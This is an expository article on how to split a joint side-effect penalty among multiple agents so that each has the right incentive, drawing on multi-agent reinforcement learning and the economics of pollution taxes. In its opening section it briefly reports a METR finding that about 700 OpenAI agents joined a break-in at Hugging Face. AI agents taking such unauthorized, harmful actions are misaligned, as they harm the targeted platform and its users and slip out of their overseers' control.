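# Dividing a shared harm penalty among agents so that each has reason to avoid side effects

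## The shared penalty and three tests for a dividing rule

When several agents work in the same place, each on its own task, they can together cause harm that none would cause alone. Someone who wants the agents to avoid that harm can measure it, turn it into a penalty and give each agent a share. Choosing the shares is difficult. Economists faced this problem with pollution and traffic, and people who build teams of robots and learning agents have since faced it too.

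Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that carry shelves between two locations. One robot with a large shelf in a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the human workers who need to get through. Each robot has what it needs to do its own job well, but its model of the world leaves out the robots' joint effect on the corridor. The robots learn about the problem only through a joint penalty, a single number that depends on all their actions, and a robot cannot tell from that number whether it or its neighbour should have waited. Joint harm has also happened outside simulation. METR (2026), in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing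 AI models.

AI researchers use the term "negative side effect" for a harm, like the blocked corridor, that an agent or group causes while doing its task and that the task's own reward does not count. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) traces side effects to incomplete objectives, since an objective that covers one aspect of the world leaves the agent indifferent to the rest. It also quotes Amodei and colleagues, who held that people's real concern here is avoiding negative externalities, a term from economics. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) explains that an externality arises when an agent gains privately from an action that harms others and does not pay an appropriate cost for it.

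Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues address the problem by adding a weighted term for the wellbeing of others to one agent's reward. In their setting, only that agent learns and the others follow fixed routines, so the blame doesn't need to be divided. It does once several agents can change their behaviour.

### Agents, harm and shares

Each of n agents chooses an action. Agent i's action a_i may be a yes or no (enter the corridor or wait) or an amount (shelves moved per hour). The joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) lists everyone's choices, and a_−i lists everyone's except agent i's. Agent i gets a private benefit b_i(a_i) that depends only on its own action. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that a robot's task reward depends only on its own situation and moves, and that the robots affect each other only through the penalty.

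The harm function H(a) gives the total harm as a number, in the same units as the benefits. A dividing rule charges agent i a share x_i(a), which leaves the agent with a payoff of

u_i(a) = b_i(a_i) − x_i(a).

An equilibrium is a joint action from which no single agent gains by changing its own action. The social optimum is the joint action with the highest welfare, meaning all the benefits minus the harm:

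W(a) = b_1(a_1) + … + b_n(a_n) − H(a).

The shares do not appear in W. What one party pays, another receives, so the payments cancel when everyone's results are added up, as Helou (2026) observes of payments in general in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*. A dividing rule can therefore raise welfare only by changing what the agents do.

### The condition for a correct marginal incentive

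Suppose the actions are amounts. A self-interested agent raises a_i as long as a little more activity brings in more benefit than it costs in penalty, and stops where the two are equal:

b_i′(a_i) = ∂x_i/∂a_i.

At the social optimum a little more activity by agent i must bring in exactly as much benefit as it adds in harm:

b_i′(a_i) = ∂H/∂a_i.

The left-hand sides are the same, so the agent's stopping point coincides with society's when

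∂x_i/∂a_i = ∂H/∂a_i.

The right-hand side is agent i's marginal harm, the change in total harm when agent i changes its action slightly and the others do not change theirs. The agent's share must therefore change with its action exactly as total harm does. For yes-or-no actions, the difference in the agent's share between entering the corridor and waiting must equal the difference in total harm.

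This condition fixes how an agent's share changes with its own action, but not the size of the share. A rule can add or subtract any amount that the agent cannot influence and still meet the condition. Every rule that meets it at every joint action has the form x_i(a) = H(a) + t_i(a_−i), where t_i depends only on what the others do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves the matching result for agents that share a common payoff. Subtracting from each agent's payoff a term that does not depend on its own action leaves the same moves profitable and the equilibria unchanged.

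Charging for marginal harm, by contrast, moves the equilibrium on purpose. Garrido-Merchán works this out on a small road network named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Traffic of total size 1 chooses between two roads. The first always takes 1 unit of time, and the second takes x when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and each trip takes 1. A planner would send half the traffic each way, for an average time of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Drivers don't choose this split because total time on the second road is x × x, which rises at the rate 2x as drivers join, but each driver experiences only x. A toll of x covers the difference. Drivers then compare 2x with 1, and half of them take each road.

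Economists call such a toll a Pigouvian tax. According to Ng and colleagues, it needs a central authority that knows enough to price each unit of harm fairly accurately and can make the agents pay. They contrast it with cap-and-trade, in which the authority fixes the total harm by issuing a limited number of permits and the agents set the price by trading them.

Equal slopes guarantee that a joint action is optimal only when benefits level off and harm grows ever faster. Otherwise, the slopes can also be equal at a poor joint action. If the condition on shares holds everywhere, any change by a single agent alters its payoff by exactly as much as it alters welfare, so the social optimum is always an equilibrium, though there may be others.

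### The three tests

1. Correct marginal incentives. For every agent and every joint action, ∂x_i/∂a_i = ∂H/∂a_i.
2. Resistance to manipulation. No agent gains by deceiving whoever computes the shares. Let θ_i be something only agent i knows, such as how much it gains from its work, let r_i be what it reports, and let U_i(r_i, r_−i; θ_i) be its payoff once everyone has reported. Then U_i(θ_i, r_−i; θ_i) ≥ U_i(r_i, r_−i; θ_i) for every report r_i that the agent could make.
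3. Bearable computation. Let C(n) be the number of times one has to evaluate the harm function to find all the shares. C(n) grows no faster than a low power of n, such as n or n².

An equal split of the harm gives each agent too little incentive to avoid side effects, even though the rule looks reasonable. Each agent's penalty is H(a)/n, so it bears only 1/n of any harm it adds, which is a third with three agents and one per cent with a hundred.

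A rule that satisfies the inequality on reports is strategyproof, which Ng and colleagues call "incentive compatible". Their example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid anything but its true value. But the inequality covers only one agent telling one lie. An agent might also register as two agents, so their shares should add up to at least the share it would have had under one name. Several agents might also agree on their reports in advance, and a rule resists this if no group can raise its combined payoff by doing so.

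The computation test rules out many dividing rules. The Shapley share, for instance, is the harm an agent adds when agents join one by one, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. As Garrido-Merchán notes, calculating one agent's share requires looking at 2^(n−1) groups of other agents. There are four such groups with three agents, 524,288 with twenty, and more than 10^29 with a hundred robots, a number Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulate.

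Whether the shares should also add up to exactly the harm is a separate question. For many harm functions, no rule can both meet this condition and give correct marginal incentives.

### Convex, concave and threshold harms

How hard the tests are to pass depends on how harm grows with activity. Harm is convex when each further unit of activity adds more harm than the one before, and concave when each adds less. A threshold harm is absent until activity reaches some level, then occurs in full.

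The corridor can produce any of these. If doubling the number of robots N makes people wait twice as often and twice as long each time, total waiting grows with N², which is convex. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead use a logarithm in their experiments, which is concave, because it hardly matters to the people outside whether ten or eleven robots are blocking the way. If the corridor has room for a person and one shelf but not for a person and two shelves, the second robot causes all the harm.

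| Robots in the corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex harm, N² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Concave harm, ln(N + 1) | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Threshold harm, 10 once N is at least 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If one of three robots leaves the corridor, the convex harm falls from 9 to 4. Each robot therefore adds 5, and the three added harms sum to 15, more than the 9 that the group causes. The concave harm falls by only 0.29, so the three added harms sum to about 0.86, less than the total of 1.39. The threshold harm does not fall, so each robot adds nothing even though people cannot get through when all three are there.

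(The logarithm fits the warehouse story a little awkwardly. With a concave harm that starts from zero, the first robot always adds the most, whereas Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that a robot acting alone does negligible harm. The corridor as they describe it looks more like a threshold followed by a plateau.)

### A running example with three agents

Three agents choose activity levels a_1, a_2 and a_3. Agent i gains 12a_i − a_i², so its first bit of work is worth almost 12 per unit, and further work is worth less and less until, at a_i = 6, more of it brings nothing. The harm is the square of total activity:

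H(a) = (a_1 + a_2 + a_3)².

Total activity is S = a_1 + a_2 + a_3. Harm rises at the rate 2S as any agent increases its activity, so the social optimum requires 12 − 2a_i = 2S for each agent. This condition is the same for all three agents, so their activities are equal and S = 3a_i. That gives 12 − 2a_i = 6a_i, or a_i = 1.5. Each agent gains 15.75, for a group total of 47.25. The harm is 4.5² = 20.25, so welfare is 27. Each agent's marginal benefit falls as its activity rises, and harm is convex, so every other joint action gives lower welfare.

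With no penalty, each agent works until more work would gain it nothing, at a_i = 6. Each gains 36, or 108 in total, while the harm is 18² = 324. Welfare is therefore −216, so switching all three agents off would have been better. An agent that cut back from 6 to 5 would lose 1 and reduce the harm by 35, but without a penalty it has no reason to do so.

If the agents worked at this level in three separate buildings, each would cause a harm of 36. The total harm would be 108, equal to their total gain, so welfare would be zero. The remaining harm of 216 comes from putting them in the same building.

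### Training signals and fines

Agents do not usually solve equations like these. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. The standard way to bring in a penalty is to subtract it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the penalised reward as

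r(s, a) − λc(s, a),

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, c is the cost, and λ is a weight that one can read as the price of the cost. In a group, agent i's cost is its share, and it learns from its task reward minus λx_i. The running example has λ = 1, because benefit and harm are already in the same units.

Often nobody can say how heavily to penalize a unit of harm. A designer can instead set a limit on the harm and let the weight adjust, rising while the agent exceeds the limit and falling while it stays below. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and each agent updates its own weight after every episode. But an agent whose weight settles at one half when it should be one is penalized for only half of its marginal harm, even if the shares are well designed.

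When the penalty is subtracted from the task reward, enough harm can outweigh any task reward. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rule this out by having their robots put the task first and reduce the penalty only by choosing among actions within a set margin of the best for the task. At the other extreme, a hard constraint requires the agent to keep harm below a limit, however much reward it gives up.

The penalty here is a training signal, a number that shapes what the agent learns, whereas a fine takes money from someone. The two can have the same effect on behaviour, and in Helou's simulation the same number serves as both. The simulated agent can reach its goal by a fast route that pollutes heavily, a slower one with moderate emissions, or a detour that reduces existing pollution. With only its own reward to learn from, it overwhelmingly takes the fast route. A subsidy for the detour that is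 the same in every situation is enough to reduce pollution and raise welfare.

Paying agents real money adds restrictions that a training signal doesn't have. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that pays outside contributors from a fixed budget. Total payments can never exceed the budget, no matter who takes part, and contributors whose private costs are higher than their payment don't take part. They note that earlier work on designing utilities for agents had not studied a budget and private costs together. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) requires only that transfers to the agents sum to at most zero, so the designer never pays out more than it takes in.

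Suppose we charge each of the three agents in the running example for the whole harm. Each share then has the correct slope, and each agent's penalty at the optimum is 20.25. When the penalties are used only as a training signal, the agents learn to stop at 1.5, and it doesn't matter that the penalties add up to three times the harm. The total does matter if the penalties are fines, because they take 60.75 from agents that earned 47.25 between them. Each agent ends up 4.5 worse off than if it had never taken part, so any agent free to leave would do so.

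Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, separates the two situations by who the agents are. The designer writes the local decision rules for cooperative machines, but has to work around the existing interests of self-interested agents. Many real systems will be mixed. A warehouse that rents robots from three firms cannot rewrite the robots' rewards, but it can fine the firms, and each firm will then decide how much of the fine to pass on to its robots during training.

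## Deciding whether the shares must add up to the harm

If robots from three firms cause 20 units of harm to the people around a warehouse, the firms will expect to pay 20 in total. Under a balanced rule, the shares always add up to exactly the harm, which compensates the victims in full and leaves no surplus to dispute. But when the designer can measure only the total harm, a balanced rule generally can't give every agent the right incentive.

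### Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied workers who share their joint output. No one can observe each worker's effort, so pay can depend only on total output. Holmstrom proved that no contract that divides exactly the total output among the workers can get every worker to put in the efficient effort. The same argument applies to harm, with the signs reversed.

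Suppose the designer sees H and nothing else. Agent i's share can then depend only on H, so write it as s_i(H). The agent raises its activity until

b_i′(a_i) = s_i′(H) × ∂H/∂a_i,

where s_i′(H) is the rise in the agent's share when harm goes up by one unit. At the social optimum, b_i′(a_i) = ∂H/∂a_i. The two conditions agree only if s_i′(H) = 1 for every agent, which means that the n shares together rise by n for each unit of harm. But the shares of a balanced rule add up to H at every level of harm, so together they rise by 1. With more than one agent, that is a contradiction.

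In *Moral hazard in teams*, notes that fill gaps in Holmstrom's own proof, Border (2004) calls this short version a fake proof. It covers only smooth rules, and a designer might prefer one that jumps. The full proof covers jumps too. If harm rises by a small amount ε from the optimum, any one of the n agents could have caused the rise by working a little more. That agent would have gained about ε, because marginal benefit equals marginal harm at the optimum. Since nobody can tell which agent it was, deterring all of them requires raising every share by at least about ε, or nε in total, but under a balanced rule the shares can rise by only ε in total. A jump doesn't help, because if one agent's share jumps up, another's has to jump down.

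The theorem needs several assumptions. Agents value money linearly, so they don't mind risk. Each agent is active at the optimum, and chance plays no part in the result. The harm is smooth, and it grows at least in proportion to activity. (A harm that jumps can escape the theorem. If one more robot would add 300 to the harm at a stroke, an agent may stay out even though it would bear only 100 of it.)

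The designer also sees only a single number, and this assumption matters a lot. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* allows the group's result to have several measurable dimensions. A balanced and efficient rule then almost always exists if the number of dimensions exceeds the total number of things the agents choose, divided by n − 1. For three agents that each choose one amount, this figure is 3/2, so two measures of the result would be enough. A designer who can observe each agent's action has even more freedom. For some harm functions, including the one in the running example, a rule that uses those actions can both balance and give correct marginal incentives.

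### Equal split and full charge in the running example

Under an equal split, each of the three agents receives a penalty of a third of the harm, S²/3. Each agent increases its activity until its marginal gain, 12 − 2a_i, equals its marginal penalty, 2S/3. All three agents are alike, so S = 3a_i and the condition becomes 12 − 2a_i = 2a_i, which gives a_i = 3. Total activity is 9 and the harm is 81. Each agent gains 27 from its work and receives a penalty of 27, so welfare is zero, the same as if no agent had worked.

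The full-charge rule penalizes each agent by the full S². Each agent then stops at the optimum of 1.5, but the penalties add up to three times the harm.

| Rule | Activity of each agent | Harm | Each agent pays | Each agent is left with | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 6 | 324 | 0 | 36 | −216 |
| Equal split | 3 | 81 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Full charge | 1.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 | −4.5 | 27 |
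| Full charge with a fixed rebate of 13.5 | 1.5 | 20.25 | 6.75 | 9 | 27 |

After the victims receive their 20.25, full charge leaves a surplus of 40.5. If the designer returns whatever surplus there is to the agents in equal parts, each agent gets back two thirds of the harm and its net share is H/3, which is the equal split again. So the designer has to either give the surplus to somebody else or return an amount that doesn't change with the harm.

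### Rebates and outside parties

The last row of the table gives each agent a fixed rebate of 13.5, so each agent's share is H − 13.5, which still rises one for one with the harm. At the optimum, the three shares add up to the harm of 20.25, and each agent keeps 9. The agents would take part with any rebate of at least 4.5, and the shares would be enough to compensate the victims with any rebate up to 13.5.

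This does not escape the theorem, because the shares add up to the harm at only one level of harm. If the harm is 16, the agents' shares total 7.5 and someone has to cover the other 8.5. If it is 30.25, the shares total 50.25, leaving a surplus of 20. To set the rebate, the designer also has to know the optimum in advance, which means knowing how much each agent gains from its work. A designer with poor information will pick a rebate that drives some agents away or creates a deficit.

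So a rebate scheme needs an outside party to cover shortfalls and keep surpluses, as Holmstrom concluded. Under the theorem, a boss or owner has a role apart from watching the workers, which is to run an incentive scheme that doesn't balance. Holmstrom argued that this would give firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide everything among themselves.

The outside party then gains when the agents cause more harm. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) makes this point about a manager who collects a large payment whenever the team falls short. Suppose that, under full charge, one agent raises its activity from 1.5 to 2.5. It gains 8 from the extra work and pays 10 more in penalty, so it would not do this on its own. But the outside party collects 30 more from the three agents and passes only 10 on to the victims. It could secretly pay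 the agent 5 to raise its activity, and both would gain at the expense of the other two agents.

A designer can avoid this by giving the surplus to someone who has no contact with the agents and no say in how they work. A public treasury nearly meets these conditions, although officials who come to rely on the income have less reason to want the harm to stop.

### Penalties that start at a threshold

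A group penalty can also be zero until harm exceeds the efficient level and then apply to everyone. Border describes the version for teams. If output reaches the efficient level, each worker gets a fixed sum that more than compensates for efficient effort. If it doesn't, each worker gets nothing. The fixed sums add up to less than the output, so some of the output is wasted or goes to an outsider.

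In the running example, we could fine every agent 21 if harm exceeds 20.25. If the other two agents each choose 1.5, an agent that ignores the limit does best by working at 6, which raises its benefit from 15.75 to 36. The fine is larger than this gain of 20.25, so the agent complies. No agent is fined in that case, which avoids the problem that full charge leaves agents worse off than if they had stayed away.

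There is a second equilibrium, in which all three agents work at 6. If two of them do, total activity is at least 12, so the third can't prevent the fine and may as well work at 6 too. Each agent then pays 21 and keeps 15, only slightly less than the 15.75 it gets when everybody complies, but the harm is 324.

Larger fines don't remove the bad equilibrium, and they add others. With a fine of 36, every way of dividing 4.5 units of activity among the agents is an equilibrium, including one in which a single agent does all 4.5 units and the other two do none. Welfare in that case is 13.5, half of what the group could achieve. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, reject fixed group penalties for this reason, and add that the penalties had worked badly in laboratory experiments. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to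 Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, note that earlier experiments had found significantly lower efficiency where doing nothing about pollution was also an equilibrium.

Rasmusen worries instead that no one will carry out the punishment. Once a team has fallen short, all its members would rather abandon the contract and share the output than throw it away. An outsider with a claim to the money will enforce the contract but, as we have just seen, also wants the team to fall short.

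### Punishing all but one

Rasmusen's own solution needs no outsider. It drops the assumption that agents don't mind risk and turns the punishment into a lottery. If output reaches the efficient level, the members share it as agreed. If it falls short, one member, picked at random, takes everything, and all the others pay as much as they can. Rasmusen calls this a "massacre" contract. In a "scapegoat" contract, one random member pays and the rest share the money. Both contracts balance because whatever some members lose, others receive.

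Suppose this scheme is applied to harm, and each of the three agents can pay at most 100. As long as harm stays at 20.25, each pays 6.75. If one agent goes from 1.5 to 2.5, harm rises to 30.25, two agents chosen at random pay 100 each, and the third receives the 169.75 left after compensation for the harm. Each agent's expected share is 30.25/3, or about 10.1, the same as under an equal split. An agent that cares only about averages still gains by misbehaving, because its benefit rises by 8 and its expected penalty by only 3.3. But misbehaving also brings a two-in-three chance of losing 100, so an agent that dislikes risk enough will stay at 1.5.

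Rasmusen proves that a contract of this kind works if the agents are risk-averse enough or the possible punishments are large enough. Among balanced contracts that treat identical agents alike, the massacre contract works whenever any other does. It makes the worst outcome as likely as possible and the best outcome as good as possible, so no other lottery with the same average puts more risk on an agent that cheats.

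The objections are fairly serious. In Rasmusen's model the result depends only on effort, so in equilibrium the lottery never takes place. If bad luck can also produce a poor result, the lottery will sometimes take place when nobody has done anything wrong, and the massacre then does more accidental damage than the scapegoat. Other equilibria may exist, as with the fixed fines. Everyone would also prefer to cancel the lottery before the draw. Rasmusen suggests making the draw after the agents have acted but before anybody knows the result, so that there is already a winner who will oppose cancelling.

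The contract also does not work for most learning agents. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so these agents treat the lottery as an equal split.

### Ambient taxes

Pollution from farmland is a real case in which the authorities can measure only the total. Fertiliser and soil run off many fields into one stream, and an inspector can test the water but can't work out cheaply which field the pollution came from. Economists call this nonpoint source pollution. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, the working paper behind a 1988 journal article of the same title, proposed to tax each farm on the pollution in the stream. This is an ambient tax. If Z is the measured pollution and Z̄ a target, farm i pays

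- t_i(Z − Z̄) + k_i when Z is above the target,
- t_i(Z − Z̄) when Z is at or below it.

The first term is negative below the target, so the farm receives a subsidy. The constant k_i is a fixed fine for missing the target. The regulator can use the tax rate, the fine, or both, and in each case can set them so that efficient behaviour is an equilibrium. Weather also affects the water, so the farms respond to the average effect of their actions on the bill.

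If we treat activity in the running example as pollution, the target is 4.5 and the right tax rate is 9, the marginal harm at the optimum. Each agent stops at 1.5, where 12 − 2a_i = 9, whatever the others do. Nobody owes anything when the group is on target, so the target has the same effect as a fixed rebate.

Segerson argued that nothing in environmental regulation requires the tax payments to equal the damage, so the regulator can ignore balance. This is right about incentives, but the regulator still has to fund the payments, which can be large because every farm gets credit for the whole group's improvement. If total activity in our example drops from 4.5 to 3.5, harm falls by 8 while the regulator pays out 27. Segerson's mixed scheme deals with this by keeping the tax rates low and making up the lost incentive with the fixed fine.

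The tax lets farmers choose the cheapest way to reduce their runoff, and nobody has to inspect their fields. But the regulator needs estimates of each farm's costs, the damage, and how each farm affects the stream. As Segerson notes, farmers can't refuse the tax and go on farming. They can give up farming, though, so a society that wants to keep its farms will hesitate to tax them too heavily.

When damage is proportional to pollution, the regulator can set the tax from the damage function alone. Suter, Poe and Vossler (2005), in *Beyond Optimal Linear Tax Mechanisms*, point out that this doesn't work when damage grows faster than pollution, because Segerson's scheme then needs costly data on each firm. They tested a tax based on the damage itself, which amounts to full charge, and groups did about as well under it as under the simpler tax.

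A regulator may not have to collect anything. In Segerson and Wu's model, farmers first get a chance to meet the target voluntarily, and the regulator imposes the ambient tax only if they fail. The threat can be enough to make them comply at the lowest cost. But the model can also have equilibria in which nobody makes an effort, or in which some farmers rely on the efforts of others. Applying the tax retroactively removes these equilibria, though it also makes the voluntary scheme much less attractive to farmers.

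### Laboratory tests of ambient taxes

In the typical experiment, participants act as polluting firms. In every round, each chooses how much to emit, learns the group's total, pays the tax and earns real money according to the points left over. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) compared a linear and a nonlinear ambient tax. Under both, emissions were close to the social optimum when participants could not communicate but fell well below it when they could, because a group that acts together counts the same harm once for each member. The experimenters then showed that a smaller tax could bring a communicating group back to the optimum.

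That smaller tax is the average Pigouvian tax, which is the ambient tax divided by the number of firms. It takes much less money from the firms, but it works only if they cooperate. In the running example, the rate falls from 9 to 3. An agent that counts only its own tax bill stops at a_i = 4.5, where 12 − 2a_i = 3. The three agents stop at 1.5 only if they decide together and so count all three tax bills.

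Follow-up experiments at the University of Strasbourg show how much depends on the conditions for cooperation. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, put 192 students into groups of eight. Each student invested between 0 and 20 tokens per round, with tokens standing for emissions. The social optimum was 64 tokens for the group, and the equilibrium for self-interested players was 152. Groups that could not communicate averaged 110, so people cooperated to some extent anyway. A free written chat every four rounds brought the average down to 85. When the same chat cost every participant 200 points, more than two thirds of what each stood to gain in a round if everybody cooperated instead of playing selfishly, groups averaged 91, and the difference from no communication was no longer statistically significant. (Only four groups played under most of the conditions,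 so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.)

Other groups in the same experiment voted on whether to hold a chat, and those who voted yes paid for it. They chose to talk once in 16 opportunities when the chat cost 200 points, and 8 times when it cost 10.

In *Is the “average Pigouvian tax” robust to the size of the group*, Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021) tested whether group size matters by comparing groups of four and eight, all with free chat. Their explanation focuses on the risk of being the only one to cooperate. A participant who keeps to the optimum while everyone else plays selfishly earns less than if all had been selfish, and this loss was larger in the groups of eight. They therefore added a third condition with groups of eight and less damage per token, which reduced this loss.

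| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 8, lower damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal emissions per person | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Equilibrium for self-interested players | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Average emissions per person | 8.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 |
| Choices exactly at the optimum | 79% | 60% | 85% |
| Loss from cooperating alone | 22.5% | 32.2% | 10.4% |

The larger groups did significantly worse than the groups of four, and lowering the damage made up most of the difference. The low risk of cooperating alone also explains why Suter and colleagues had such good results in 2008 with groups of six, where cooperating alone cost only about 3 per cent. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the two kinds of eight-person group differed only at the 7 per cent level of significance, and lowering the damage changed the tax rate and the target as well as the risk. The middle column also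 appears to come from the free-chat sessions in the 2016 paper (84.67 tokens per group is 10.58 per person), so it is not an independent test.

A regulator choosing between the full and the average tax has to guess whether the polluters will cooperate, because the full tax makes a cooperating group cut back too much and the average tax makes polluters who act separately cut back too little. Millock and Salanié show in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* that not knowing which kind of group it faces severely limits what the regulator can achieve with ambient taxes. If the regulator can pay to monitor emissions, the best policy is to offer a low ambient tax to cooperative groups and an individual emission tax to the others.

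#### Groups of unequal firms

In theory, an ambient tax should work equally well whatever the firms' sizes. Suter, Vossler and Poe (2009) found in *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* that the distribution of firm sizes significantly affected how groups behaved, sometimes for the better and sometimes not. Suter and Vossler (2014) then ran an experiment in *Towards an Understanding of the Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms* with students and dairy farmers from upstate New York, using unequal firms and random variation in pollution. Students and farmers both met the target as groups, but farmers who played small firms polluted less than students in the same role, and farmers who played large firms tended to pollute more.

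This matters because a group can hit its target wastefully, with some members cutting back too far and others not far enough. Spraggon (2013), in *The impact of information and cost heterogeneity on firm behaviour*, notes that in several experiments groups hit the target while individuals were far from their best choices. Giving participants less information about the other polluters didn't stop groups from reaching the target, but it hid more of this inefficiency. Reporting only total emissions will therefore make the tax look better than it is.

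#### Fairness and opting out

Regulators have rarely tried any of this outside the laboratory. Suter and colleagues (2006) mention one example, a tax on farmers in the Florida Everglades that falls if phosphorus in the water drops by more than 25 per cent. The usual objection is that a farmer who has spent a lot on cleaner methods may still have to pay because of the neighbours or the weather.

Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer, in *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, tested a way around this objection. Instead of paying a tax, participants lost some or all of an existing subsidy when pollution exceeded the target. They could lose no more than the subsidy, so once it was gone, further pollution cost them nothing. In theory this created an additional bad equilibrium, but in practice the groups came close to the optimum, as they did under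 an ambient tax. Another version made the policy fairer by letting participants protect their whole subsidy if they bought a technology that reduced emissions. Many more of them bought it, and pollution stayed about the same, but welfare fell significantly because this was a more expensive way to cut pollution.

### Fines, insurance and training rewards

Whether the shares must add up to the harm depends on who would keep or cover the difference. Fines on firms move real money, so someone must keep any surplus and cover any deficit, and firms that would lose by taking part can leave. A regulator backed by a treasury can let total fines differ somewhat from the harm. A mutual insurance pool, whose members jointly pay for the harm they cause, has little scope to do this, because members' contributions have to cover the claims and any surplus belongs to the same members. If only total claims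 can be observed, Holmstrom's theorem applies to the pool in full. Outside shareholders could keep the surplus, but they would then profit from claims.

This difficulty does not arise with a training reward. No money changes hands, so nobody can profit by making the agents fail, and the agents cannot refuse to take part. A designer who trains all the agents can therefore use full charge and drop the rebate.

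The shares may again have to add up to the harm if the agents belong to different owners. Suppose three firms each rent one robot to the warehouse and split the fine equally. Each firm could train its robot on the whole harm, but it pays for only a third of any harm the robot adds, so a firm that wants to make money will train its robot on that third.

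## Charging each agent the harm it adds

Full charge gives each agent the right incentive, but it also makes every agent pay for harm that the others would have caused without it. The difference rule subtracts that part. It compares the actual harm with the harm that would have occurred if agent i had taken a baseline action c_i while the others acted as they did:

x_i(a) = H(a) − H(c_i, a_−i).

The most common baseline is absence, which means zero activity in the running example and staying out of the corridor in the warehouse. The agent is then penalized for the harm that its presence adds.

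### Why the incentive is correct

The baseline c_i is a constant and a_−i lists only the other agents' actions, so H(c_i, a_−i) stays the same whatever agent i does. If agent i switches from a_i to a_i′, the subtracted terms cancel, and

x_i(a_i′, a_−i) − x_i(a_i, a_−i) = H(a_i′, a_−i) − H(a_i, a_−i).

The share changes exactly as total harm does, so the marginal incentive is correct. The agent's payoff can also be written in terms of welfare:

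u_i(a) = W(a) − [Σ_j≠i b_j(a_j) − H(c_i, a_−i)].

If the baseline is the agent's absence, the bracketed term is the welfare the others would have without agent i. The agent then keeps exactly the welfare its presence adds, so it gains by taking part only if the group also gains from its participation.

In the running example, each agent stops at the optimum of 1.5, as it does under full charge, and the harm is 20.25. Without one of the agents, the harm would be 3² = 9. Each agent is charged the difference, 11.25, and keeps 4.5 of the 15.75 it earned, whereas under full charge it made a loss. The three shares add up to 33.75, which is 13.5 more than the harm.

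With other harm functions, the charges total less than the harm. If N robots cause a harm of 10·ln(1 + N), three of them cause 13.86 and two would cause 10.99. Each robot pays the difference, 2.88, so the rule collects only 8.63 and somebody else must cover the remaining 5.23 for the victims. The rule charges every agent as if it had arrived last, so the total is too high for a convex harm, too low for a concave one and sometimes zero for a threshold harm.

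### Choosing the baseline

The proof requires only that agent i cannot influence c_i. Any such baseline gives the same behaviour, but the amount collected varies widely. The table shows this for the running example at the optimum. Its last column shows how fast an agent's share rises when another agent increases its activity.

| Baseline | Harm subtracted | Each agent pays | Total collected | Effect of another agent's activity |
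| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (full charge) | 0 | 20.25 | 60.75 | 9 |
| Absence | 9 | 11.25 | 33.75 | 3 |
| Fixed default of 1 | 16 | 4.25 | 12.75 | 1 |
| Fixed default of 1.5 | 20.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed default of 6 | 81 | −60.75 | −182.25 | −9 |

In every row, the agent's share rises by 9 per unit of its own activity, so the agent stops at 1.5. With a default of 6, which agents choose when there is no penalty, the designer rewards each agent for holding back, and the rewards total nine times the harm. This would be absurd as a system of fines, but as a training signal it gives a correct but noisy incentive.

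A warehouse robot's absence is easy to define, but some systems don't work normally with a part missing. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of an image and another agent writes the final report. To measure one regional agent's contribution, the experimenters generated the report again without its output. The writing agent does not normally work with an input missing, so the difference between the two reports also depended on how well it could compensate.

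A default action can avoid this, but choosing one for every new task takes detailed knowledge of the task. Huang (2026) makes this objection in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* and instead takes the default from the agent's own past behaviour.

### Why agents learn faster than under full charge

A learning agent has to infer from its penalties how much of the harm it caused. Suppose one agent in the running example is comparing activity levels of 1 and 2 while the other two are still experimenting, with a combined activity of 2, 3 or 4.

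| Others' combined activity | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full charge, agent chooses 1 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Full charge, agent chooses 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| Difference rule, agent chooses 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Difference rule, agent chooses 2 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

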